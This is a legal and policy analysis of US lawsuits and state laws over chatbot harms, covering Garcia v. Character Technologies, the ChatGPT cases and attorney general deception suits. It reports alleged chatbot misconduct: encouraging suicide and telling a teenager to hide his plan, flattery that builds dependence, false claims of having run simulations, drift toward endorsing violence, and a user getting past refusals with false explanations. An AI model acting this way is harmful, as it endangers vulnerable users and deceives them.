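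Experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that chatbots can change people's beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans each talk to GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, and instructed the model to argue against it. After three rounds, belief had fallen by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

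In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues then tested whether a chatbot could also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. They recruited 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told GPT-4o to argue either for or against it. A version without safeguards was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it, and the standard version produced similar results. A later conversation correcting the false claims reversed the increase in belief.

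These experiments make conversation C more plausible, but they don't show that it happens. The researchers told the model which side to argue, whereas the chatbot in conversation C becomes extremist without being told to. Believing a conspiracy theory is also a long way from supporting an attack, let alone carrying one out. A closer test would give simulated users a mild political grievance and run each conversation for several hundred turns. Raters would judge whether each reply endorsed violence, without knowing how far into the conversation it came. As in any check for drift, some of the simulated users would state the whole grievance in their first message.

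In these cases, the chatbots appear mainly to have reinforced existing thoughts and given practical help. Chail had chosen his target and obtained his crossbow before he started using Replika. Van Rootselaar brought up violence herself, and Soelberg had been unwell for years. Gates's lawsuit comes closest to describing a chatbot that led someone towards violence, but over a marriage rather than an ideology. None of these people closely resembles the user in conversation C, who arrives with no extremist views and gets them from the chatbot.

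These cases offer limited reassurance, since they became public because someone attacked or allegedly tried to kill another person. A user whom a chatbot drew into extremist politics but who never hurt anyone would probably not appear in a lawsuit or criminal trial.

A chatbot can also influence whether someone commits violence without having suggested it, because many people who think about violence never act on it. Van Rootselaar allegedly told ChatGPT in spring 2025 that she sometimes thought about doing bad things but hadn't done them. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots discouraged violence much less often than self-harm, so they may be least dependable when the person at risk is someone other than the user.

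## Suing a chatbot company in US courts

People harmed by a chatbot in the United States mostly sue under state law, so the rules in Florida differ from those in California. As of early December 2026, no US jury appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused a user's suicide, financial ruin or violence. The most detailed ruling on such a claim is the *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in Garcia v. Character Technologies, which Sewell Setzer's mother brought over his death. Character.AI, its two founders and Google asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. In May 2025 she let most of it continue, assuming for that decision that the mother's allegations were true.

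| Claim | Result | Judge Conway's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Continued | The app is a product as far as the claim concerns its design |
| Negligence | Continued | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control |
| Failure to warn | Continued | Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known the danger |
| Breach of a Florida law on online sexual conduct with children | Continued | Neither side had properly argued whether the messages broke it |
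| Deceptive trade practices | Continued | Characters allegedly insisted that they were real people |
| Unjust enrichment | Continued | The defendants allegedly gained subscription fees and personal data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | There was no physical contact, and the conduct was directed at the son, not his mother |

### Is a chatbot a product?

Claimants prefer strict product liability because it doesn't require them to prove carelessness. Companies try to avoid it by calling the chatbot a service, as Character.AI did in Florida and OpenAI does in California. They can also cite cases in which courts refused to treat ideas and words as products. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms.

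Judge Conway accepted that principle but distinguished the app from what its characters wrote. Garcia complained about content, including sexual messages and remarks on suicide. She also complained that the app did not check ages, had no way to report problems, gave characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material. The judge held that the app is a product so far as the claims arise from defects like these rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. A Florida trial court had made the same distinction for Lyft's app, which a man blamed for distracting the driver who hit him.

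Drift falls close to the line between defective design and expression. A lawyer can describe a missing age check without quoting a single message, but can show that a safeguard failed at turn 200 only by quoting what the chatbot wrote. A family that sues would argue that the defect is the failure of a control the company built, and that the reply is only evidence of it. The company would answer that any claim that depends on a reply's wording is about expression. The family has the better argument if the chatbot refused the same request at the start, because the company had evidently designed it not to give that answer. The family's argument is weaker if the chatbot was a companion character that stayed in its intended role throughout.

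### What counts as a defect

US courts mainly use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The jury considers how serious and likely the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, how much that design would have cost, and what users would have lost under it.

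California allows claimants to use either the consumer-expectation test or the risk-benefit test. The state's Supreme Court held in Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978) that, under the risk-benefit test, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's Supreme Court favoured the consumer-expectation test in 2015 and declined to require proof of a safer alternative design, which some other states demand. Judge Conway did not have to choose a test in Garcia.

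A chatbot might refuse to discuss suicide methods at turn 1 but discuss them at turn 200. An ordinary user who saw the first refusal has good reason to expect another, and nothing on the screen shows that the protection has weakened. The company can respond that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, and that jurors have no everyday experience of how a model handles a long conversation. In Soule v. General Motors (1994), California's Supreme Court barred the consumer-expectation test where jurors cannot know from ordinary experience how safely a complex design should perform. But a judge might well decide that jurors don't need engineering knowledge to know how a chatbot should answer a suicidal teenager.

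Under the risk-benefit test, much of the argument would be about feasibility. The refusal at turn 1 proves that the company could build a model that recognised the request as dangerous, but not that it could build one that would keep refusing for 200 turns. Newer models do better on the same conversations, as GPT-5.4 did compared with GPT-4o, but the company will say that nobody had such a model when it released the old one. A claimant has a stronger argument about measures that were already available. According to Adam Raine's parents, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, so the company could have made repeated flags interrupt the conversation without inventing new technology.

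Federal courts don't accept changes that a company made after an injury as evidence that the old design was defective, although a claimant may use them to rebut the company's claim that a safer design was impossible. California's state courts have accepted such changes as evidence of a defect in strict liability cases since 1974.

Juries would also have to weigh how a safer design would affect other users. Suppose 100 of a million long conversations are dangerous, and a check on whole conversations catches 80 of them but wrongly interrupts 1% of the rest. It would interrupt about 10,000 harmless conversations, or 125 for each dangerous one it caught. If the interruption is a short message with a helpline number, the burden is small. If the company ends the conversation or calls the police, it has a serious argument that the safer design would itself cause harm.

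### Duty and warnings

A negligence claim also needs a duty of care. In Florida, people are not usually liable for someone else's suicide unless they had custody or control of that person, as a hospital has of a patient. Garcia conceded that Character.AI had no physical custody of her son, and Judge Conway found that she had cited no authority for treating control over the app as equivalent. The claim survived under a more general rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, must take precautions.

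In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. OpenAI might cite this precedent against a claim that ChatGPT should have done more to get a user professional help. It is much less useful against the allegation that ChatGPT encouraged a suicide or advised a teenager to hide a suicide plan, because that claim concerns harm the product caused rather than help it failed to give.

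In a failure-to-warn claim, the claimant must show that a warning would have made a difference. Under Florida law, the claim fails if the claimant did not read the product's existing warnings or already knew the risk. The defendants argued that Garcia should have described a history of restricting her son's technology or reading software warnings, but the judge found no legal authority for requiring this. In a teenager's case, a warning to the parents may matter more than one shown to the teenager.

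The company must also have known about the danger or been able to discover it. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. That was four months after Adam Raine died and eight months before Mathias Habib did, so the Habib family should find it easier than the Raine family to prove what OpenAI knew. OpenAI might respond that the acknowledgement warned the public, but it appeared on the company's blog, which few 15-year-olds or their parents read.

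Plaintiffs have a harder time establishing a duty to victims who never used the chatbot. A woman suing over the Florida State University shooting alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

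The general rule in US law favours OpenAI, because people normally have no duty to protect one stranger from another. The best-known exception is Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect anyone whom a patient seriously threatens. Tarasoff, however, involved a therapist rather than a chatbot company, and the patient had made clear whom he meant to kill.

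Victims may do better by suing over a dangerous product than over a missing warning. Florida extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976, according to US District Court for the Middle District of Florida records in Garcia, so an injured person need not have bought or used the product. A company's claim that it "could not have known" is far weaker when its staff had reviewed the attacker's account and banned it, as OpenAI has admitted happened in the Tumbler Ridge case.

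### Causation when the user acts

The claimant has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defect. Suppose a person's risk of suicide over some period would be r with safe replies and R with the replies the chatbot gave, and that the bad replies never lower the risk. If the person dies by suicide, the probability that safe replies would have prevented the death is (R − r)/R, which exceeds one half only when R is more than twice r. If the replies raised the risk from 10% to 15%, the probability is one third and the claim fails. An increase from 4% to 10% gives a probability of 60%.

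Nobody has measured these risks for chatbots, so both sides would rely on psychiatrists who had read the logs. California juries decide whether the defect was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which it normally isn't if the harm would have happened anyway. A single exchange may persuade a jury more than any statistic. For example, Adam Raine's parents allege that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans so that someone would stop him, and that ChatGPT asked him not to. If a jury believes this, it can identify a specific chance of rescue that the reply discouraged him from seeking, although he died two weeks later.

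A user's existing illness does not defeat the claim. In general, a defendant who worsens a vulnerable person's condition is liable even if a healthier person would not have been harmed. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a plaintiff with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his existing delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt. He would have to prove what harm the chatbot caused beyond the illness itself, which is difficult but possible if the chat log shows his condition changing.

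The company next argues that the user's own decision broke the chain of causation. Courts traditionally treated suicide this way, and many still do unless an exception applies. The exception that best fits these cases applies when the defendant's conduct was careless because of the risk of suicide. A chatbot needs suicide safeguards because some users are suicidal, so a suicide is a poor reason to excuse the company when those safeguards fail. The same reasoning can apply when a user is violent toward others, but that is usually harder to foresee.

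In Commonwealth v. Carter (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her suicidal boyfriend, by text and phone, to go through with his plan. The court accepted that her words had caused his death and rejected her free-speech defence. The case was criminal and concerned a person's deliberate conduct, so it does not settle whether a software company is liable, but it helps answer the argument that words can never be the legal cause of a suicide.

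### Free speech and Section 230

Character.AI's main defence in Garcia was the First Amendment. In a passage quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank, the company argued that courts had consistently dismissed claims over allegedly harmful speech, including speech alleged to have led to a minor's suicide. In McCollum v. CBS (1988), for example, a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. Character.AI also argued that its users had a right to receive its characters' messages.

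Judge Conway allowed the company to invoke its users' rights. But she found that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. They had compared the characters to video game characters without showing how the two were alike in relevant ways. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model. Judge Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage of the case that the output is speech.

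Garcia's lawyers overstated their victory. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) says the chatbot's outputs are not protected speech, a question the judge left open. Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, highlights the judge's qualifier, "at this stage". The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

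The critics have a point, because if readers have their own right to receive text, it is not obvious why the protection should depend on whether a human chose the words. But Character.AI's precedents are not a close match. A chatbot writes to one person about that person's own plans, which is closer to what happened in Carter than to selling a record with the same song to everyone.

According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, Garcia also argued that even if the output counts as speech, speech in furtherance of harmful conduct has no protection. She added that age checks and obscenity filters would not change how the company delivered any protected speech, and that the judge should in any case apply intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding than strict scrutiny. These arguments work well for an age check but are less convincing for a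 claim that the chatbot should have disagreed with a user's opinions, because a court would then be deciding which opinions the chatbot may express.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a separate defence, protects an online service from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. This is why people generally cannot sue a social network over another user's post. Judge Conway's order contains no ruling on it. A plaintiff can reply that the company's own model generates the chatbot's messages, and the statute denies immunity to a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the content.

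A company could argue that its model only rearranges material from users and its training text. This argument is most plausible when a chatbot repeats a user's words or quotes a web page, and least plausible when it invents "evidence" of a conspiracy. Claimants can also rely on Lemmon v. Snap (2021), in which a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. The court held that the claim concerned Snap's own product design, not anything a user had published.

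### Misuse and the terms of use

Companies also blame the user. OpenAI says that Adam Raine broke its terms by getting around the safeguards. Misuse is a complete defence only if it was so unusual that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. This is hard to argue about a teenager who gives a false explanation after a refusal, because OpenAI trains its models to resist people who do that.

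Foreseeable misuse can still reduce compensation. Suppose a jury values the harm at $1 million and finds the user 60% at fault. In California, the claimant would receive $400,000. In Florida, under a rule adopted in 2023, a claimant who is more than 50% at fault generally receives nothing. Juries are supposed to judge a teenager against other people of the same age, not a careful adult.

The terms of use can send a dispute to arbitration or limit what the company owes, but they are a weaker defence to personal injury claims than they appear. Courts generally refuse to enforce terms that exclude strict liability for injuring a consumer. Minors can cancel most contracts, as Garcia did on her son's behalf, and someone attacked by a user never agreed to the terms.

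### How Garcia ended, and Character.AI's bankruptcy

No appeal court reviewed Judge Conway's reasoning. On 7 January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement included Google and the two founders. The local broadcaster KEYT reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not available. In late February the settlement was still pending while lawyers argued over fees, according to a case history in Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

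The order is still useful to other claimants because it sets out arguments that a judge has accepted. However, it does not bind other courts, and the case never reached trial, so nobody knows whether Garcia could have proved the alleged defects.

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which a company reorganises or sells itself under a court's supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that lists potential litigation liabilities and high costs among the causes. It also reports, citing the news site 404 Media, that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month as of August.

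A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims have to submit them in the bankruptcy, where they normally share whatever remains after secured lenders and the costs of the case are paid. A family whose settlement Character.AI had not fully paid would be in much the same position for the unpaid part. The public settlement terms do not show how much, if any, was still unpaid in October, or whether Google had agreed to pay instead.

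Character.AI's bankruptcy may leave little money for claimants. The company owed more than $50 million when it filed, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, with an offer worth over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney would pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Together, the two deals would bring in about $45 million in cash, which is less than the company's debts. If losses continued at the August rate, the company would also lose more than $20 million between the filing and the planned completion on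 31 December. Any liability insurance could provide extra money for claimants.

The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). If the court agrees, the buyer will generally not be liable for past injuries from the app, and claimants will have to seek payment from the sale proceeds. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December. The platform's buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This protects their privacy, but the chat logs are the main evidence in any claim by a teenager's family, so lawyers will want an assurance that somebody is keeping them.

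Claimants therefore have more reason to sue Google, which is not bankrupt. Judge Conway had allowed two theories against it. One was that Google supplied a component of the product, because the underlying model was allegedly developed at Google, which helped integrate it into the app. The other was that Google knowingly assisted Character.AI by providing computing services tailored to its needs, after Google's researchers had warned of the dangers. A bankruptcy plan cannot easily remove such claims, because the US Supreme Court held in Harrington v. Purdue Pharma (2024) that a plan may not release companies outside the bankruptcy from liability without the claimants' consent.

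### The cases against OpenAI

OpenAI is now the main defendant in US chatbot litigation. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). Nine involve people already mentioned or the families of other users who died: the Raine, Shamblin, Lacey, Enneking and Fox cases; the claims by Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin; and the suit by First County Bank for the estate of Suzanne Adams. The other three are DeCruise, Jacquez and Gray. The proceeding has since grown to 33 lawsuits.

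OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam Raine's father and the bank opposed it. The opponents probably wanted to avoid delay, since the order paused every case until a coordination judge was in place and blocked new motions over evidence and the adequacy of the complaints. The Raines had sued months before most of the others and had the most to lose from waiting. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* reports that the Judicial Council of California then ordered the coordination, with the cases centralised in San Francisco. Each plaintiff still has to prove their own harm and its cause.

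The lawyers who sought coordination expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in all the cases. The best guide to those defences is therefore probably OpenAI's answer to the Raines' lawsuit, in which it denies causation and blames misuse. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product or to have set a trial date.

A related case is proceeding in federal court. Emily Lyons, who administers the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, sued OpenAI over his killing of his mother and his suicide. In March 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause her case because the bank's suit over the mother's death was already pending in state court. Chief District Judge Richard Seeborg refused, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. A federal court may defer to a parallel state case in exceptional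 circumstances, but he doubted that the state case would resolve Lyons's. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or caused either death.

His explanation still matters for later claims. He wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that led to the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged them in a way that led to the son's suicide. OpenAI may also have known of only one of these risks, which would affect the failure-to-warn claims, because knowing that some users harm themselves does not prove that a company foresaw an attack on somebody else.

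### Applying the law to the three conversations

Conversation A supports the strongest lawsuit of the three. If the teenager dies, the parents can sue for their own loss and, through the estate, for claims the teenager could have brought. If the teenager survives with injuries, a parent or guardian can sue on the teenager's behalf. The early helpline referrals help to prove a design defect, because they show that the chatbot could detect the danger and that its later replies departed from what the company intended. The advice to keep the plan secret helps to prove causation, because it discouraged the teenager from telling the people most likely to intervene. The company would still argue that the teenager might have died anyway. If the teenager gets help in time and suffers no lasting injury, the chat log would be equally strong evidence of fault, but there would be little harm to compensate.

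In conversation B, the user can show a clear loss of 60,000 dollars but will struggle to find a claim that covers it. Product liability in California and Florida generally excludes pure economic loss, and California usually excludes it from negligence too. In the Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), the state's Supreme Court refused compensation to local businesses that had lost income when a gas leak drove residents from their homes, even though those losses were foreseeable. Florida has applied this exclusion only to product liability since 2013, so a negligence claim is possible there, but the user would have to persuade a court that a chatbot company has a duty to protect its users' savings.

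The user could instead claim negligent misrepresentation, which does cover financial loss. This requires a false statement of fact on which the user reasonably relied. A false statement that the chatbot had run simulations and the engine worked would be a better basis than "Your idea is worth millions", which sounds like opinion. The user would struggle to show that the reliance was reasonable if the screen warned throughout that the chatbot makes mistakes. Consumer protection law might let the user recover the subscription fees, but ten months at $20 a month is only $200. As Brooks's and Madden's lawyers have recognised, the user's best chance of recovering the savings is probably to prove a psychiatric injury and claim the money as one of its consequences.

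The injured stranger in conversation C has no such problem, because medical bills and pain are ordinary damages and the terms of use do not apply. As a bystander, the stranger could sue over the chatbot's design in either state. It would be difficult to prove that the company should have foreseen the violence and that the user's crime did not break the chain of causation. A record of earlier warnings about the account would help prove both.

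The First Amendment is also a bigger obstacle here than in the other two conversations. If the chatbot's output is speech, praise for an attack is political advocacy. Under Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the government can punish advocacy of violence only when it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. Replies that urged this user to attack a particular person that evening might meet this standard, but weeks of extremist opinion probably would not. Even if the stranger won, the attacker would bear much of the blame. If a California jury found a negligent company 20% at fault, the company would owe only 20% of the compensation for pain and suffering, though it could have to pay all the medical bills.

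## US state chatbot laws and attorney general lawsuits

States can act sooner than private claimants, who must have suffered harm before they can sue. Some states have passed laws on how companies must run companion chatbots. Attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, have also sued OpenAI and Character.AI under older consumer protection laws that apply to all dishonest businesses.

### What California and New York require

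California and New York passed two of the first laws on companion chatbots.

| | California (SB 243) | New York (General Business Law, Article 47) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Which chatbots | Those capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship | Those designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship |
| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol for preventing such content, with a crisis referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts | Reasonable efforts to detect and address such thoughts, with a crisis referral |
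| Regular reminders | For known minors, every three hours: take a break, and the chatbot is not human | For all users, at the start and every three hours: the chatbot is not human |
| Who can sue | Anyone whom a violation injures | The attorney general |
| Amount | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Up to $15,000 a day |

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), forbids a company to let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the company maintains the suicide protocol. The company must publish details of the protocol and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. For users it knows are minors, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. From July 2027, it must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals it issued. The law does not replace other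 legal duties, so a family can sue under it and for negligence at the same time.

New York's main requirement, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, is that an AI companion must have a protocol for detecting a user's suicidal or self-harming statements and referring that user to a crisis service.

Washington and Oregon followed in 2026 with companion-chatbot laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. In California, a bill to amend the section containing most of SB 243's duties was before an Assembly committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots*.

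### Does ChatGPT count as a companion?

California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. The law exempts a bot "used only for" customer service, productivity, technical assistance and similar purposes. People also talk to ChatGPT about loneliness and love, so OpenAI would have trouble claiming that exemption for it. In *California Companion Chatbot Bill*, the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims also expects the law to affect some chatbots that were not designed purely for social use.

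New York defines a companion by its design, as a system that remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes systems that a company primarily designs and markets for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers ChatGPT, citing its own report that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. The state could reply that OpenAI also built in the memory and the affectionate manner. The same figure would not help OpenAI much in California, where one social use defeats a claim that people use the product "only" for work.

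Utah's law, in force since May 2025, is narrower than either. It covers mental health chatbots, roughly those that the supplier presents as offering therapy or that a reasonable person would believe can provide it. A homework assistant that a teenager gradually starts confiding in might never meet that definition.

### No duty depends on where the conversation is heading

The California and New York reminders depend only on time. A teenager who chats for 40 minutes every evening for six weeks spends 28 hours with the chatbot and may never see one. SB 243 doesn't define a continuing interaction, so a company could argue that the three-hour count restarts with each new chat. New York's reminder would reach an adult in Allan Brooks's position about four times in a 14-hour day. It would state that ChatGPT is not human, but Brooks already knew that, and his mistake was to believe the chatbot's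 claims about mathematics.

The suicide protocol requirement comes closer to addressing drift, at least in California. The law there requires a protocol "for preventing the production of" suicide and self-harm content, which covers the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages. A family could argue that a protocol doesn't prevent anything if it works at turn 1 and fails at turn 200. The company would answer that the law requires it to maintain a protocol, not to guarantee every reply. I think the family has the better reading when the company already knows that its protocol weakens in long conversations, but the wording allows both readings.

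New York's duty is weaker on this point because something the user says has to trigger it. If a chatbot raises the subject of suicide first, as Mathias Habib's family alleges, the law does not yet require a referral.

The annual reports that California's SB 243 requires will not show the problem either, because they count referrals to help but not the replies that contradict them. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, which a company would report under the law as more than 100 referrals.

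One older kind of law, privacy law, does address how long minors use a service. Montana's privacy statute restricts design features that "significantly increase, sustain, or extend a minor's use" of a service without consent, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, an opinion piece for the privacy association IAPP. Montana is now using the statute against OpenAI. It might prohibit a chatbot from making a teenager feel guilty for leaving, but it might not cover a chatbot that approves a suicide plan over a series of short chats.

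### How a deception claim works

The attorneys general have mostly avoided these gaps by suing over what OpenAI told the public. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names OpenAI and Sam Altman and contains ten counts, including negligence, defective design and public nuisance, but it relies mainly on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act.

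Under that law, a statement or omission is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer and leave that person worse off. Florida therefore begins with OpenAI's public statements, including a social media post that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". But the state alleges that the free version had no age check, that parents got no alerts unless they linked their account to their child's, and that chatbots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

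OpenAI's knowledge matters mainly for the penalty. Florida can ask for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida cites a 2023 technical report in which OpenAI warned that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes. The state also alleges that OpenAI cut safety testing for GPT-4o from months to one week and that Altman overruled staff who asked for more time.

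The best evidence that a company knew about drift is OpenAI's admission in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. OpenAI would have to explain why any unqualified assurance it gave parents after that date was not misleading. Attorneys general can also point to their own warnings. In December 2025 a bipartisan group of them wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others about harm to vulnerable users, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025).

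In a deception claim, the state has the advantage of not having to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, as Adam Raine's parents must. It can use his chats as evidence that the safety statements were misleading, even if he would have died anyway. Florida gives up this advantage in its negligence and design counts, where it would have to prove that OpenAI's conduct caused harm.

A deception claim also avoids much of the argument over free speech and Section 230, because the state is suing over OpenAI's own advertising. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, and Section 230's protection for content provided by others does not cover a company's own statements.

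It is hard to decide what OpenAI promises when it calls ChatGPT "safe". OpenAI could call a statement such as "safety is core to our mission" an aspiration that nobody can prove false. "Helps keep teens safe by default" is more specific, though "helps" limits the claim. The statement could be true of most teenagers and still mislead parents about a child who talks to ChatGPT every night. OpenAI's blog post about long conversations wouldn't necessarily correct an advertisement that parents saw elsewhere.

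The factual claims in Florida's complaint are less careful than its legal theory. Florida alleges that ChatGPT agreed with Allan Brooks in 86% of their communications, but that figure comes from an analysis of a little over 200 messages in one conversation. It also alleges that ChatGPT "never refused to participate" in Adam Raine's discussions, although his parents describe an exchange in which it first resisted and gave crisis resources. The complaint presents sycophancy as a feature OpenAI introduced deliberately, while OpenAI describes it as a training mistake. A jury could find the advertising deceptive without accepting any of these claims, but OpenAI's lawyers will use the errors to attack the rest of the complaint.

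### The other suits against OpenAI

Eight more states sued on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts, but Bernard and Hendrix note that the states share the same counsel and that large passages of their complaints are identical, so their agreement adds little evidence. Zweifel-Keegan thinks the states filed separately so that local juries would hear the cases.

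Arizona's five counts, as he summarises them, apply the theory to a wide range of conduct. The first alleges false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app-store ratings. The second accuses OpenAI of hiding its use of flattery and human-like behaviour to make users dependent. This count is the closest to drift because dependence builds up over many conversations. The other three allege the release of a dangerous product without adequate testing or age checks, unlicensed medical, legal and accounting advice, and poorly secured tests of autonomous agents. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents, friends or the authorities, according to Levy's Associated Press report, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

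The remaining complaints vary with each state's law. Arkansas also alleges negligence, public nuisance, defective design and violations of its children's online privacy law. Iowa seeks higher penalties because of harm to older residents and says OpenAI targets them with its events.

Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October, also for deception. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, was then running for the US Senate with the support of Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI (Klibanoff, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, 2026). That is a reason to read his press statements sceptically, but it doesn't affect whether OpenAI's advertising was true. California sued in November, alleging deceptive safety claims and public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Nearly all the October plaintiffs are Republicans, but Arizona and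 California have Democratic attorneys general.

OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that it already has protections for children and will keep improving them. It said that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and that anyone under 18 needs a parent's permission. It also wants to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". That is reasonable as policy, since a court order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors, but it doesn't address an allegation that OpenAI misled people.

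OpenAI also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. That average doesn't show how many teenagers use it for hours a day, and they are the users of most concern here. If 99% of teenagers spent 12 minutes a day on it and the other 1% spent five hours, the average would still be just under 15 minutes.

### What the states want, and where the cases stand

The size of a civil penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. Florida's maximum is $10,000 per violation, so OpenAI would owe up to $100,000 if the court counted ten misleading advertisements, and up to $1 billion if it counted each of 100,000 teenagers' accounts. Judges can set a lower figure, and the money goes to the state rather than to bereaved families.

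The states also want court orders. Florida has asked the court to ban misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a summary by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. Texas wants OpenAI to bar minors altogether and to have a court-appointed expert approve new models, as Smalley reported in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026). Some of the October suits seek orders halting advanced AI testing until specific safeguards are in place.

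Florida made the furthest-reaching request on 28 September, when it applied for an order to stop OpenAI developing new models on the ground that the company can't control its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Such an order would fit poorly with a complaint about teenagers and misleading advertisements. It might also delay improvements, since newer models have generally done better on tests of conversations like these.

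The states are optimistic because of two recent cases against Meta, though neither decided anything about chatbots. New Mexico won a $375 million jury penalty and then a $567 million order to remedy a public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety on social media.

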